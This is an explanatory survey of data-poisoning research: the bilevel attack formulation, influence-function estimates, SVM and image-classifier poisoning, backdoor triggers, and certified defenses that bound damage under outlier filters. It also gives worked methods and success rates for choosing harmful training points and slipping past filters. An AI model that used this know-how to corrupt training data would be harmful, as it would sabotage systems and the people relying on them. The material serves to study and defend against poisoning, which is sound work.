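# Finding harmful training points in data poisoning without repeated retraining

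## Why testing a poisoning point means training the model again

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine learning model through its training data. It is possible because the people who train models rarely write all of their own data. They scrape it from the web or collect it from users, so anyone who can put up a page or open an account can add harmful examples. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) lists Microsoft's chatbot Tay as a real case of poisoning. Tay learned from its conversations with the public and picked up offensive statements from them.

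An attacker who can add only a few training examples wants the ones that do the most damage, and a defender whose model malfunctions wants to know which examples caused the problem. Both need to measure how much harm a particular example does. The straightforward way is to train the model with the example, train it again without it, and compare the results. Much of the research since 2012 has looked for ways to avoid repeating this thousands of times.

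### Training and its vocabulary

A spam filter, for example, is trained on a list of emails, each labeled "spam" or "legitimate". This list is the training set, and each email together with its label is one training point. The filter is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, written together as θ. A simple filter has one parameter per word and adds up the parameters for the words in an email, while a large neural network has billions of parameters.

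A loss function gives each prediction a penalty, which is small when the filter is right and large when it is confidently wrong. The training loss, L(θ; D), is the average penalty over the training set D, and training is a search for parameters θ that make it low. The usual method uses the gradient, a list of numbers that shows how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. The computer adjusts the parameters by a small step in the direction opposite the gradient, recalculates the gradient, and repeats. The final parameters, θ̂ ("theta hat"), are the trained model. Test loss is the average penalty over emails that were not in the training set, and it better indicates how well the filter will work in use.

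### What the attacker may want

In an indiscriminate attack, the attacker wants the model to do badly on ordinary test data as a whole. A spam filter, for example, might do so badly that its owner switches it off. A targeted attack changes the output on particular inputs that the attacker has chosen. It might send one company's invoices to spam. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes another case, in which a speech recognition system gets one person's pronunciation of one digit wrong. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) points out that targeted attacks are hard to notice because the system goes on working for most users.

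A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small pattern in an image or an odd phrase in an email. Because the attacker must both alter the training data and insert the trigger at test time, Goldblum and colleagues treat backdoors separately from attacks that alter only the training data.

### The attacker's problem has another problem inside it

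Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, write the indiscriminate attack as an optimisation problem. The attacker sees the clean training points Dc and the test points Dtest, and chooses a set of poisoning points Dp to add. Leaving out the filters that a defender might use to screen the data, the problem is:

> maximise over Dp: L(θ̂; Dtest)
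>
> subject to: |Dp| = ε |Dc|
>
> where: θ̂ = the θ that minimises L(θ; Dc ∪ Dp)

The first line is the attacker's aim, a high test loss. The attacker really wants a high error rate, but that moves in jumps, one test point at a time, so Koh and colleagues replace it with a smooth loss that has a gradient. The middle line is the attacker's budget. The poisoning fraction ε is the number of poisoning points divided by the number of clean ones, so ε = 0.03 on 1,000 clean points allows thirty. The last line is the victim's training run, which is itself an optimisation problem. A problem that contains another in this way is called a bilevel problem.

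For the other goals, only the first line changes, and the training run remains part of the problem. In Goldblum and colleagues' version of the targeted attack, the attacker minimises the loss on one chosen input, using the label the attacker wants the model to give it. For a backdoor, the attacker would score the model on inputs that carry the trigger.

Dp appears in the training loss, because the victim trains on it, but not in the first line, which contains only θ̂ and the test set. Dp therefore affects test loss only through θ̂, so the attacker can't tell how much harm a candidate point will do from the point alone. A mislabelled email may change how the filter treats a whole class of messages, or it may have no effect because a hundred similar emails with correct labels outweigh it. To find out, the attacker needs the θ̂ that results from training with that point, and a different candidate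 means a different θ̂. Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, likewise conclude that the model needs retraining for every candidate. Adjusting a point also requires retraining. In the algorithm of *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* (2020), the model must be trained again from a fresh start after every update of the poisoning points.

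### Counting the runs

Suppose the attacker has 1,000 candidate points and one training run takes ten minutes. Testing each candidate separately, by adding it to the clean data and training the model again, takes 10,000 minutes, or about 6.9 days.

That ranks points individually, but the attacker wants a set of thirty. The thirty points that are most harmful individually may not make a good set, since several may be near-copies that do the same damage. A more careful procedure is greedy selection, which permanently adds the most harmful candidate to the data, rescores the remaining 999 with that point included, adds the most harmful of those, and repeats until it has thirty. This takes 1,000 + 999 + … + 971 = 29,565 runs, or about 205 days on one machine. Runs within a round are independent, so a thousand machines would cut the wait to five hours, but the total computation would still be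 205 machine-days.

Testing every possible set is infeasible because there are about 2.4 × 10⁵⁷ ways to choose 30 points from 1,000. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar count for an economist who wonders whether removing 16 households from a study of 16,500 could overturn its result. At one second per analysis, checking every group of 16 would take over 10⁴⁶ years.

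### Points that do harm only together

Greedy search assumes that points which do harm as a group also do some harm alone. Suppose a classifier gives each input the majority label among its five nearest training points, and the five nearest to a test email all have the correct label. Adding one or two mislabelled emails very close to the test email doesn't change the prediction, but adding a third flips it. A greedy search therefore gives each of the three a score of zero, and even if it adds one by luck, the other two still score zero. It will add any unrelated candidate that does slight harm on its own ahead of them.

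Linear regression has a milder form of the problem, and there the algebra is exact. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, study removal: which k points, if an analyst dropped them, would change a fitted slope β̂ the most? For a single explanatory variable x, dropping a set S changes the slope by

> β̂ − β̂₋S = (sum of x·r over the points in S) ÷ (sum of x² over the points that remain)

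where r is a point's residual, its vertical distance from the fitted line. Every point adds something to the top of the fraction and takes something away from the bottom. A point with a large x² shrinks the bottom and so magnifies whatever the other removed points contributed, which no score for single points can register.

Deleting points greedily, one at a time, can miss the best pair to delete, even with only four points. The least-squares line through the origin for (1, 60), (2, 19), (2, 19) and (1, −136) is flat. An analyst who can delete two points and wants the steepest downward slope would, if greedy, delete (1, 60) first, because that brings the slope to −6.7, while deleting either point at x = 2 brings it to −6.3. The best second deletion then gives −19.6, but deleting both points at x = 2 gives −38.

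Konrad and Kuschnig show a case with five points in which greedy search picks the strongest single point and can never drop it, although the best set of three leaves it out. For this one kind of problem, they also give a procedure that they prove ends at the best set. It starts with a guess at the size of the effect and scores each point as x·r plus the guess times x². It then takes the k points with the highest scores, replaces the guess with the actual effect of that set, and repeats the scoring and selection until the set stops changing. The procedure depends on the exact formula above, though, and a deep network has no such formula.

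It is less clear how often greedy selection goes wrong in practice. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) proves that a simpler heuristic, scoring each point once and taking the top of the list, fails on data of a certain form because points can amplify or cancel each other's effects. Huang and colleagues compared several approximations on synthetic and real regression data, and only the greedy method that rescores after every removal passed all their tests. So the 205-day procedure may be better than the small counterexamples suggest. But their tests included no adversary, and a poisoner could look for arrangements of points on which a greedy search does badly.

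### The defender's version

The defender also has to choose data by its effect on the trained model. The poisoning points are already in the training set and the model already misbehaves, so the defender needs to find the points whose removal, followed by retraining, would eliminate the bad behaviour. Testing any choice of points directly means training the model again without them.

For one point z the direct answer is leave-one-out retraining. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, traces the idea back to work by Cook and Weisberg in 1982 and defines a point's influence on a test example as

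> (test loss after training without z) − (test loss after training on everything)

The score is positive if the model got worse without z and negative if it got better. A poisoning point in an indiscriminate attack should have a negative score. Scoring all n points requires n + 1 training runs, or about 19 years for a million points at ten minutes a run.

Retraining is the ground truth for both sides, because a faster estimate is right only insofar as it matches the result of training on the changed data. Researchers who test such estimates therefore have to do at least some of the training runs. *dattri* (2024), which presents a software library for data attribution (estimating which training points caused a given model behaviour), trained 5,000 models for each of two small experiments on images of handwritten digits.

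Even then, a single comparison may not be reliable, because training starts from random parameters and takes the data in random order. Two runs on identical data therefore give somewhat different models. The appendix of *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) warns that this noise is often larger than the effect of removing one point. Averaging over repeated runs reduces the noise, but *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) says that this approach, though sound in principle, needs an extremely large number of runs. Halving the error takes four times as many. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of removing 50 text sequences, one at a time, from a training set of only 1,024. They used GPT2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards, and repeated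 everything with 50 random seeds, for a total of 2,550 training runs.

Removing a single training point can have a real effect despite the noise. In an experiment on a small neural network in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), predictions of the average output after removing single points matched the retrained models rather well. But *Generalized Group Data Attribution* (2024) argues that with billions of training examples, removing one is unlikely to change the model in a statistically detectable way, and that scoring examples individually may not even be a well-defined task.

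Poisoning is another reason to look at groups of points. If an attacker places four mislabelled emails near the test email in the five-neighbour example, that is one more than needed to make the prediction wrong. Removing any one of them still leaves three wrong votes out of five, so the prediction does not change and all four get a leave-one-out score of zero. Removing at least two corrects the prediction.

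### Where the savings come from

Later methods save training runs at different places. For the attacker with 1,000 candidates and thirty places to fill, the arithmetic looks like this:

| Procedure | Training runs | Time at ten minutes a run |
|---|---|---|
| Train once for every candidate | 1,000 | 6.9 days |
| Greedy choice, with training for every score | 29,565 | 205 days |
| Greedy choice, with one training run per round and estimated scores | 30 | 5 hours |
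| Estimated scores from one trained model, no retraining | 1 | 10 minutes |
| The same, plus five retraining runs to check the chosen set | 6 | 1 hour |

The times leave out the work of computing the estimates, which can be heavy.

Some methods avoid retraining altogether by computing the scores from an existing model. Influence functions, for instance, use the derivatives of one trained model to estimate how it would change if a training point were given slightly more or less weight. Other methods leave out the victim's training run. Beta Poisoning, an attack from 2021, uses a simple density estimate to find points typical of one class and gives them the label of another, without predicting what the model will learn. These points can be easy to detect because they cluster near the middle of the class they imitate. Gulciftci and Gursoy found that two simple distance-based checks identified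 them without error on two standard image datasets.

An attacker can update all the poisoning points with only one retraining per round, however many points there are. In the basic attack that Koh and colleagues start from, the attacker trains a model on the clean data plus the current poisoning set Dp, uses that model to compute a direction in which to move each poisoning point, moves them all a little, and trains again. Metagradients, which carry the derivative back through a whole training run, also give a direction for every point at once. Both calculations take a lot of compute, and Koh and colleagues still found theirs slow when the data had many dimensions.

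Retraining can also serve only as a final check on a set that the estimates have already picked. In the experiments in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026), the scores come from the final model alone, and retraining without the top-ranked examples then shows how many test predictions depended on them. Li and colleagues did the same with groups ranging from 128 examples to a quarter of a training set of 232,585 text blocks. With a fixed number of passes over the data, however, a smaller training set also means fewer training steps, so part of any change after removal comes from the shorter training. Comparing the effects of removing two sets of equal size avoids this problem.

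## 2012–2017: Estimating a point's effect from one trained model

An attacker can improve a poisoning point, such as an image of a handwritten digit, by slightly changing its pixels. Testing a change to each pixel of a 28 × 28 image separately would take 784 training runs for one round of improvement. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) showed how to calculate all 784 effects from one trained model.

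### Moving one point against a support vector machine

A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with a boundary and is trained to keep a clear strip, the margin, on either side of it. Its penalty, the hinge loss, is zero for a point on the correct side and beyond the margin, and otherwise grows with how far the point falls short. Training points beyond the margin do not affect the boundary. Points exactly on the margin's edge help determine the boundary's position, and points that fall short influence it with a fixed maximum weight.

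At the trained solution, the edge points satisfy a set of equations that place them exactly on the edge. If the attacker shifts the poisoning point slightly and no training point crosses the edge as a result, these equations must still hold, so the boundary must move to compensate. Biggio and colleagues differentiated the equations to get a small linear system whose solution is the rate at which the boundary moves. From that rate, they calculated how quickly the loss on a separate validation set changes with each feature of the poisoning point.

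In their attack, the attacker copies a point from one class and gives the copy the other class's label. The attacker then calculates the slopes, moves the point a small fixed step in the most harmful direction, updates the SVM, and repeats until the validation loss almost stops rising. Every step still needs an updated model, but an incremental method adjusts the previous solution instead of retraining from scratch. The attack also works on SVMs with curved boundaries.

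Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on pairs of handwritten digits (7 against 1, 9 against 8, and 4 against 0), using 100 training images for each pair. In the runs they show, one poisoning point raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Before optimisation, when the point was just an ordinary digit with the wrong label, it did much less damage. One point is about 1% of such a small training set, so these results are weak evidence of how the attack would affect training sets of realistic size. Results also varied a lot between random draws of the data.

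The method needs small steps because the equations change whenever a training point crosses the edge of the margin. If the poisoning point ends up beyond the margin, it no longer affects the boundary and the search stalls. The attacker must also know the training data, or have a similar sample, and must control the poisoning point's label. Biggio and colleagues note that a spammer can send any message but can't decide how users will label it. They optimised several poisoning points one at a time and left joint optimisation to later work.

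### Replacing the training run with its optimality conditions

Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, turned the idea into a general method. The hard part of the bilevel problem is the requirement that θ̂ minimises the training loss. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), its gradient is zero exactly where the loss is lowest, so Mei and Zhu replaced the inner minimisation with the equation setting the gradient at θ̂ to zero. For learners whose training has constraints, they used the corresponding Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions.

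The equation links θ̂ to the data without giving a formula for θ̂. If the data change slightly, θ̂ must change so that the gradient stays at zero. From this requirement, the implicit function theorem, a standard result in calculus, gives the derivative of θ̂ with respect to every number the attacker can alter. The attacker uses it to take a step, retrains the model on the altered data, and repeats.

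Mei and Zhu's attacker wants a model to learn particular parameters while altering the training data as little as possible, measured by the squared changes to the features. In one experiment, they altered data on 1,600 wines so that an SVM would rely almost entirely on alcohol content to predict quality. The optimised attack required a total change of 370, while a simpler attack required 515. In another, they made a logistic regression spam filter (a linear model that outputs probabilities) ignore the word "credit" with a change of 232, compared with 390 for simply deleting the word from the data. Because they let the attacker edit every training example, the results don't show what a few added points could do.

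Their third example was a line fitted to the yearly number of frozen days on Lake Mendota in Wisconsin from 1900 to 2000. The line slopes downward, and the attacker wanted it flat. When the penalty was the sum of squared changes, the best attack changed every year's value slightly. When it was the sum of absolute changes, the best attack made one large change, to the last year. So whether a poisoning attack is spread out or concentrated can depend on how the changes are penalized.

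The method requires a convex learner, which rules out ordinary neural networks. It also requires changes that the attacker can make gradually, such as raising a measurement. Mei and Zhu left label-flipping attacks to future work.

### The influence formula

The same reasoning can score a whole training point instead of a change to its features. Statisticians had done this since the 1970s, mostly on very small datasets, to find observations with an outsized effect on a fitted model. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied the method to much larger models.

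Write ℓ(θ; z) for the loss on one point z, so that L(θ; D) is the average of these losses over the n training points. Now add z to the training loss with a small extra weight w, and let θ̂(w) be the parameters that training then produces. Because θ̂(w) is at a minimum, the gradient there is zero:

> ∇L(θ̂(w); D) + w ∇ℓ(θ̂(w); z) = 0

This holds for every small w, so the left side doesn't change as w changes, and its derivative with respect to w is also zero. At w = 0 that derivative is

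> H · dθ̂/dw + ∇ℓ(θ̂; z) = 0

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. The second term is the push from the new point, and the first is the resistance from the existing data as the parameters move away from their old optimum. Solving for the change in the parameters gives

> dθ̂/dw = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ̂; z)

The attacker cares about test loss, which depends on w only through θ̂. By the chain rule, its rate of change is the test gradient multiplied by the rate at which the parameters move:

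> dL(θ̂; Dtest)/dw = −∇L(θ̂; Dtest)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ̂; z)

Each existing point has a weight of 1/n in the average, so multiplying this by 1/n estimates the effect of adding z. If z is already in the training set, multiplying by −1/n estimates the effect of removing it. An attacker looks for points to add that give a large positive result, and a defender looks for points to remove that give a large negative one.

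The inverse Hessian accounts for how strongly the rest of the data constrain each parameter. If a word appears in only a few emails, they constrain its parameter weakly, so one mislabelled email containing the word can change it a lot. A mislabelled email has little effect on the parameter for a common word. Koh and Liang showed why this matters with a logistic regression model that separates 1s from 7s. When the inverse Hessian is left out, every training image of a 7 appears to help the model recognise a test image of a 7, but including it reveals that many of those images are harmful.

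For an attacker who wants to move an existing point, there is a second version of the formula. Let z have features x, and change them by a small amount δ. Then

> change in test loss ≈ −(1/n) ∇L(θ̂; Dtest)ᵀ H⁻¹ [∇ₓ∇θ ℓ(θ̂; z)] δ

The matrix in square brackets contains the rates at which the point's gradient changes with each of its features. Everything before δ multiplies out to a vector with one number per feature, and moving the point in that vector's direction raises test loss fastest. Koh and Liang acknowledge that this leads to the same attack Biggio and colleagues had derived for SVMs.

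Some changes can't be made gradually, such as adding a word to an email or switching its label from "spam" to "legitimate". For these, the attacker can score the old and new versions of the point with the first formula and take the difference. Koh and Liang suggest this for text and for label changes, but they didn't test it as an attack.

### A model that is just an average

A simple example is a model with one parameter, θ, trained to equal the mean of some numbers. The loss for a number x is ½(θ − x)², so its gradient is θ − x and the Hessian is 1.

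Suppose nine points are at 0, so θ̂ = 0, and a tenth is added at 10. Its gradient is 0 − 10 = −10 and its weight is 1/9, so the formula estimates that θ̂ will rise by 10/9, or about 1.11. The mean of all ten points is 1, so the true rise is 1.

The same point can also be removed from the ten-point model. The gradient is 1 − 10 = −9 and the weight is −1/10, so the estimated change is −0.90. The true change is −1.00, because the mean goes back to 0.

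Both errors arise because the formula keeps the Hessian at its old value. Adding the point raises the curvature of the training loss from 1 to 10/9, which makes the parameter harder to move. Removing the point from the ten-point model lowers the curvature from 1 to 9/10. Dividing each estimate by the new curvature gives exactly 1.00 and −1.00. With 1,000 points at 0 instead of nine, the estimate for adding a point is only 0.1% too high. The percentage error doesn't depend on the new point's distance, so with nine points at 0, the estimate is 11% too high whether the tenth point is at 10 or at a million.

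Estimating the change in test loss introduces another error. Suppose the only test point is at −2. When the tenth training point is added, the formula multiplies the test gradient, 2, by the estimated shift in θ̂, 1.11, and predicts that test loss will rise by 2.22. It actually rises by 2.50, from 2.00 to 4.50. The formula underestimates this rise, even though it overestimates the shift in θ̂, because test loss climbs more steeply as θ̂ moves away from the test point. If the test point is at 0, the test gradient is zero, so the formula predicts no harm, but test loss actually rises by 0.50. A first-order estimate therefore gives no guidance to an attacker who starts from a model that already fits the test data perfectly.

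The estimate for moving a point is more accurate in this example. If the outlier in the ten-point model moves from 10 to 11, the estimated change in θ̂ is 0.1, which is exactly right because the mean changes in proportion to the change in any one point.

### Avoiding the inverse

Koh and Liang avoid building the Hessian, which has one row and one column for every parameter. For a model with a million parameters, that is 10¹² entries, or about four terabytes of memory at four bytes each. Inverting it would take roughly 10¹⁸ operations, since the time grows with the cube of the number of parameters.

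They rely on a procedure from Pearlmutter's *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian* (1994) for multiplying the Hessian by a list of numbers v. The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction v. To approximate it, one can calculate the gradient at θ̂ and again a tiny step away along v, then divide the change by the size of the step. Pearlmutter derived an exact method that takes about as much computation as calculating a gradient.

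These products are enough to find s = H⁻¹∇L(θ̂; Dtest), because s solves Hs = ∇L(θ̂; Dtest). One method, conjugate gradients, improves an initial guess using one Hessian-vector product per step. In theory, an exact answer can take as many steps as there are parameters, but a good approximation usually takes far fewer. However, each step requires a pass over the entire training set.

Koh and Liang found that a sampling method was faster. It starts with s equal to the test gradient g and repeatedly replaces s with g + s − Hs. If s stops changing, Hs equals g, which is the equation to solve. With a single parameter, H = 0.5 and g = 1, the successive values of s are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, approaching the correct answer of 2. To save time, each step uses the Hessian of one randomly chosen training point instead of the full Hessian, and averaging several runs reduces the resulting noise. If the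 loss has too much curvature, it must first be scaled down, or the values may grow without limit.

The attacker needs to solve for s only once, because it depends on the test data and the trained model but not on the candidate. The estimated effect of adding any candidate z is then

> −(1/n) s · ∇ℓ(θ̂; z)

which takes one gradient and one multiplication of two lists. The attacker from the first section, with 1,000 candidates, would train one model, solve for s once and calculate 1,000 gradients. Solving separately for each candidate's parameter change would give the same scores but take 1,000 solves. For an indiscriminate attack, s comes from the average gradient over the whole test set. A defender investigating several unrelated errors needs a separate s for each one.

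The influence attack of Koh and colleagues also uses a single solve per round to move all the poisoning points, although it was still slower than the alternatives in the same paper. The attack must still retrain the model in each round, which can be infeasible for deep networks, according to *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks*.

### How well the estimates match retraining

The derivation assumes that the training loss is smooth and strictly convex, that training has reached the minimum, and that the change in weight is small. Neural networks usually violate the first two assumptions. Their loss has many local minima, and training often stops before reaching any of them. The Hessian may then have negative eigenvalues, and retraining may lead to a different minimum.

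Koh and Liang handle negative curvature with damping, which adds a constant λ to the diagonal of the Hessian so that the approximated loss curves upward in every direction. They also argue that the formula may still rank points correctly if training stops before the model reaches a minimum but close to one. Further training would move the parameters somewhat, but that movement would be roughly the same whichever point the analyst reweights. The formula estimates the additional movement due to the point itself.

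They checked the formula against leave-one-out retraining, beginning with a case that meets its assumptions. They trained a logistic regression model with 7,840 parameters on 55,000 images of handwritten digits and picked a test image that it got wrong. They then retrained the model 500 times, each time leaving out one of the 500 training images with the largest estimated effects in either direction. The predicted and actual changes in test loss matched closely. The sampling method was also accurate with ten runs of 5,000 steps each, fewer steps in total than there were training images. A single run was noisier but still found the most influential images.

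The harder test used a convolutional neural network, a type designed for images, with only 2,616 parameters and trained on a tenth of the data. The network had not converged after 500,000 training steps, and its Hessian had negative curvature, so Koh and Liang added damping. For the 100 most influential training images, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86.

That is a good result for a model that breaks two of the assumptions, but the test was easy. After removing an image, Koh and Liang continued training from the existing parameters for 30,000 steps instead of starting again from random ones. This removes much of the randomness between training runs and makes the model less likely to reach a different solution. The network was also tiny, and a correlation can be high even if all the predicted changes are too large or too small. Later researchers found much weaker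 agreement for larger networks and for groups of points, and in 2025 Zhao and colleagues still described influence-based poisoning of deep networks as an open challenge.

Non-smooth losses caused a problem that was easier to fix. The hinge loss has a sharp corner, and its second derivative doesn't indicate how close a point is to that corner. For an SVM that separated 1s from 7s, the formula greatly overestimated the effects of removing points. Koh and Liang kept the trained SVM but calculated influence with a slightly rounded version of the loss, and the estimates' correlation with the results of actual retraining rose to 0.95.

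### An attack on an image classifier

Koh and Liang then used the second version of the formula to alter training images. They took Inception v3, a pretrained image recognition network, and retrained only its top layer to tell dogs from fish, with 900 training images of each. Freezing the other layers turns the problem into logistic regression on fixed features, so the training loss is convex.

The model classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. For each of these, Koh and Liang tried to make the model misclassify the image by altering training images without changing their labels. They calculated which direction of change to the training pixels would most increase the loss on the test image, changed the pixels slightly in that direction, retrained the top layer, and repeated this 100 times. They kept the changes so small that each altered image was identical to the original when rounded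 to the 256 brightness levels of a standard image file.

| Training images altered, out of 1,800 | Test images that the model then got wrong, out of 591 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 335 (57%) |
| 2 | 77% |
| 10 | 590 |

Each of these attacks targeted one test image and used its own altered training set. Koh and Liang also tried to change the predictions for 30 photographs of one dog at once, and altering a single training image flipped 16 of them.

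Unlike Biggio and colleagues' attack, this one doesn't require control over labels, since a person checking the altered dog picture would still label it "dog". The best images to alter were ambiguous. The image used against the 30 photographs showed both a dog and a fish, and was the training example the model was least sure about. Such images have a high loss, and so a large gradient.

However, the setting also favoured the attacker. Retraining one layer takes little computation, so Koh and Liang could run 100 rounds for each of 591 test images, a total of 59,100 for the single-image attacks alone. Saving the altered images in a standard 8-bit file would erase the changes, so a real attacker would need to supply images at higher precision or make larger changes. Although the pixels barely changed, the features that the top layer received moved by about the typical distance between a training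 image and the centre of its class. Koh and Liang note that a defender might detect the attack by examining these features.

### Finding bad labels and tracing errors

Koh and Liang tested whether the formula could help a defender find mislabelled emails in a spam filter's training data. They flipped the labels of a random 10% of 4,147 training emails from the Enron collection, then simulated a person who inspects emails in a chosen order and corrects any wrong labels. Because this person has no clean test set, Koh and Liang ranked each email by its influence on its own loss, which estimates how much worse the model would do on that email without training on it. A mislabelled email often scores high because the other emails point to the opposite label, and the model fits the wrong label only because it trained on that email.

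Across 40 repetitions with different flipped labels, checking emails in this order found the errors faster than checking those with the highest training loss first, and much faster than checking at random. But a poisoner wouldn't flip labels at random, and several similar emails with the same wrong label could mask one another, as in the five-neighbour example.

Another experiment started from a wrong prediction, which is closer to the situation of a defender whose model has begun to make errors. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression model on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital. The data included only 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the 21 who had not, so three of the remaining four had returned. The model then made wrong predictions for many children in the test set.

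The cause was hard to see from the model's parameters, since 14 of the 127 features had larger parameters than the one marking a patient as a child. Koh and Liang instead picked one child whom the model had got wrong and calculated the influence of every training patient on that prediction. The four children in the training data had influences 30 to 40 times as large as the next most influential patient's. Three of them had pushed the model towards the error and the fourth had pushed against it. Because there were only four, each had a large effect alone, which made them easy to find with a method that scores patients one at a time.

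## 2017: Using training loss to stand in for test loss

An attacker who moves poisoning points with influence functions must still retrain the model after every round, and the search can get stuck at a set of points that no small move improves. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, avoided both problems by having the attacker maximise training loss on the combined clean and poisoning points instead of test loss.

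They study indiscriminate attacks on a defender who discards outliers and trains on the rest. The attacker therefore chooses only from an allowed set F, the points that would pass the defender's filter. Some limit of this kind is necessary, because *The poison of dimensionality* (2024) proves that a single unrestricted poisoning point can make an undefended linear or logistic regression learn any parameters the attacker likes.

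### From test loss to training loss

The method relies on three relations, which hold for a given model θ:

> L(θ; Dtest) ≈ L(θ; Dc)
>
> L(θ; Dc) ≤ L(θ; Dc) + ε L(θ; Dp)
>
> L(θ; Dc) + ε L(θ; Dp) = (1 + ε) L(θ; Dc ∪ Dp)

The approximation holds if the model generalises, meaning that it does about as well on new data as on the clean data it trained on. Test points and clean training points come from the same source, so for a model fixed in advance, the average losses on the two sets differ only by chance. But the learner's model depends on the training points, and the attacker has seen those points and can influence the model. The two averages must therefore be close for every model the learner might end up with. Steinhardt and colleagues get this from a standard theorem about linear models with bounded parameters.

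The inequality holds because a loss is never negative, so adding the poisoning points can't lower the total. The equality only changes the denominator. With 1,000 clean points and 30 poisoning points, the left side is the total loss on all 1,030 points divided by 1,000, while L(θ; Dc ∪ Dp) is the same total divided by 1,030. Test loss is therefore at most about 1.03 times the combined training loss.

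In the original bilevel problem, the attacker works on test loss and the learner on training loss. After the substitution, both act on the same function:

> maximise over Dp in F: the minimum over θ of L(θ; Dc) + ε L(θ; Dp)

This is called a saddle-point problem, because the solution resembles the middle of a saddle, which is the lowest point in one direction and the highest in another. It becomes much easier if the learner chooses θ first and the attacker responds. For a fixed θ, the loss on the poisoning points is an average of separate losses, so the attacker can maximise it by putting every poisoning point at the one allowed point with the highest loss. What remains is to minimise

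> U(θ) = L(θ; Dc) + ε × (the highest loss ℓ(θ; z) of any allowed point z)

The function U contains no trained model θ̂ that depends on the attacker's choice. If the loss is convex, U is convex too, so small downhill steps approach its minimum without getting stuck elsewhere.

### One gradient step per point

The algorithm starts with all parameters at zero and finds the allowed point with the highest loss under the current parameters. It adds that point to the poisoning set and takes one gradient step to reduce the clean loss plus ε times the loss on the new point. It repeats these steps until it has εn points.

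Without the gradient step, the algorithm would add the same point every time. The step makes the model fit that point slightly better, so another point may then have the highest loss. The search therefore partly accounts for the learner's reaction without training a model to completion. Koh and colleagues use a version that takes a number of steps before it starts collecting points, so that the early, nearly untrained parameters don't influence the choice.

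In each round, the attacker with 1,000 candidates and thirty places to fill calculates 1,000 losses and takes one gradient step. Thirty rounds fill all the places, provided the attacker may use a candidate more than once. The attacker then trains the model once to measure the damage, whereas greedy selection with retraining needed 29,565 training runs.

The attacker can find the highest-loss point without a list of candidates. For a linear SVM with labels y of +1 or −1, the hinge loss is max(0, 1 − y θ·x), where θ·x is the model's score for the input x. The highest-loss point has the smallest y θ·x, and a standard optimisation program can find it for each label. On handwritten digits, Steinhardt and colleagues found that the algorithm put most of its points close to a single location on the edge of the allowed set.

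### A ceiling on the damage

The same calculation limits what any other attacker could achieve. For any parameters θ that the algorithm visits, the combined loss at θ is at most U(θ), whatever allowed points an attacker adds. The learner picks the parameters with the lowest combined loss, so its combined loss is also at most U(θ). Every value of U is therefore an upper bound on the combined loss an attacker can cause, and the algorithm keeps the lowest one.

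Training on the points the algorithm has collected gives a floor, since a real attack can reach the resulting combined loss. Steinhardt and colleagues proved that the gap between floor and ceiling is at most the average regret of the gradient steps. Regret measures how much worse the changing parameters did than the best fixed parameters, chosen in hindsight, would have done. With a suitable step size, the average regret shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of poisoning points, so for large datasets the attack comes close to the ceiling.

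This gives an upper bound on test loss only under some assumptions. The model must generalise, and the filter must not discard clean points that the model needs, because the derivation assumes that the learner trains on all of the clean data. The loss must also be convex. With a non-convex loss, an attacker might trap training in a bad local minimum where the loss is above U. The calculation also needs the clean data without any poisoned points, so it can test a defence on a known dataset but can't guarantee that a deployed system is safe.

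Steinhardt and colleagues tested linear SVMs protected by two filters used together. One removes points too far from the centre of their class, and the other checks only a point's position along the line between the two class centres. They first assumed an "oracle" defender who knows the true centres. An attack that succeeds against this defender should also threaten real ones, who know less. They then had the defender estimate the centres from the poisoned data.

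| Dataset | Class centres | ε | Test error before | Test error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 1 against 7 | true | up to 0.3 | 1% | at most 4% (ceiling 7%) |
| Dogfish | true | up to 0.3 | 1% | at most 4% (ceiling 10%) |
| IMDB reviews | true | 0.03 | 12% | 23% |
| Digits, 1 against 7 | estimated | 0.3 | 1% | 40% |
| Dogfish | estimated | 0.3 | 1% | 22% |

The ceilings apply to the error rate as well as the loss, because every misclassified point has a hinge loss of at least 1. Koh and Liang's attack succeeded on Dogfish, their set of dog and fish photographs, but it targeted individual test images, so its success is consistent with the low errors here. Biggio and colleagues attacked a digit classifier that had no filter and was trained on far fewer than the 13,007 images used here. Flipping labels and following the gradient of test loss both did worse than the new attack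 against these filters. The gradient method seemed to get stuck in local minima.

The IMDB result took 750 reviews added to a training set of 25,000. Most of the model's 89,527 word features are irrelevant to whether a review is favourable, which gives the attacker many ways to build harmful points that don't look like outliers. Spam emails from the Enron collection were also much easier to attack than the images. For both text datasets, the ceiling was well above what the attack achieved. The attack had to use whole-number word counts, as in real text, but the ceiling ignored this restriction.

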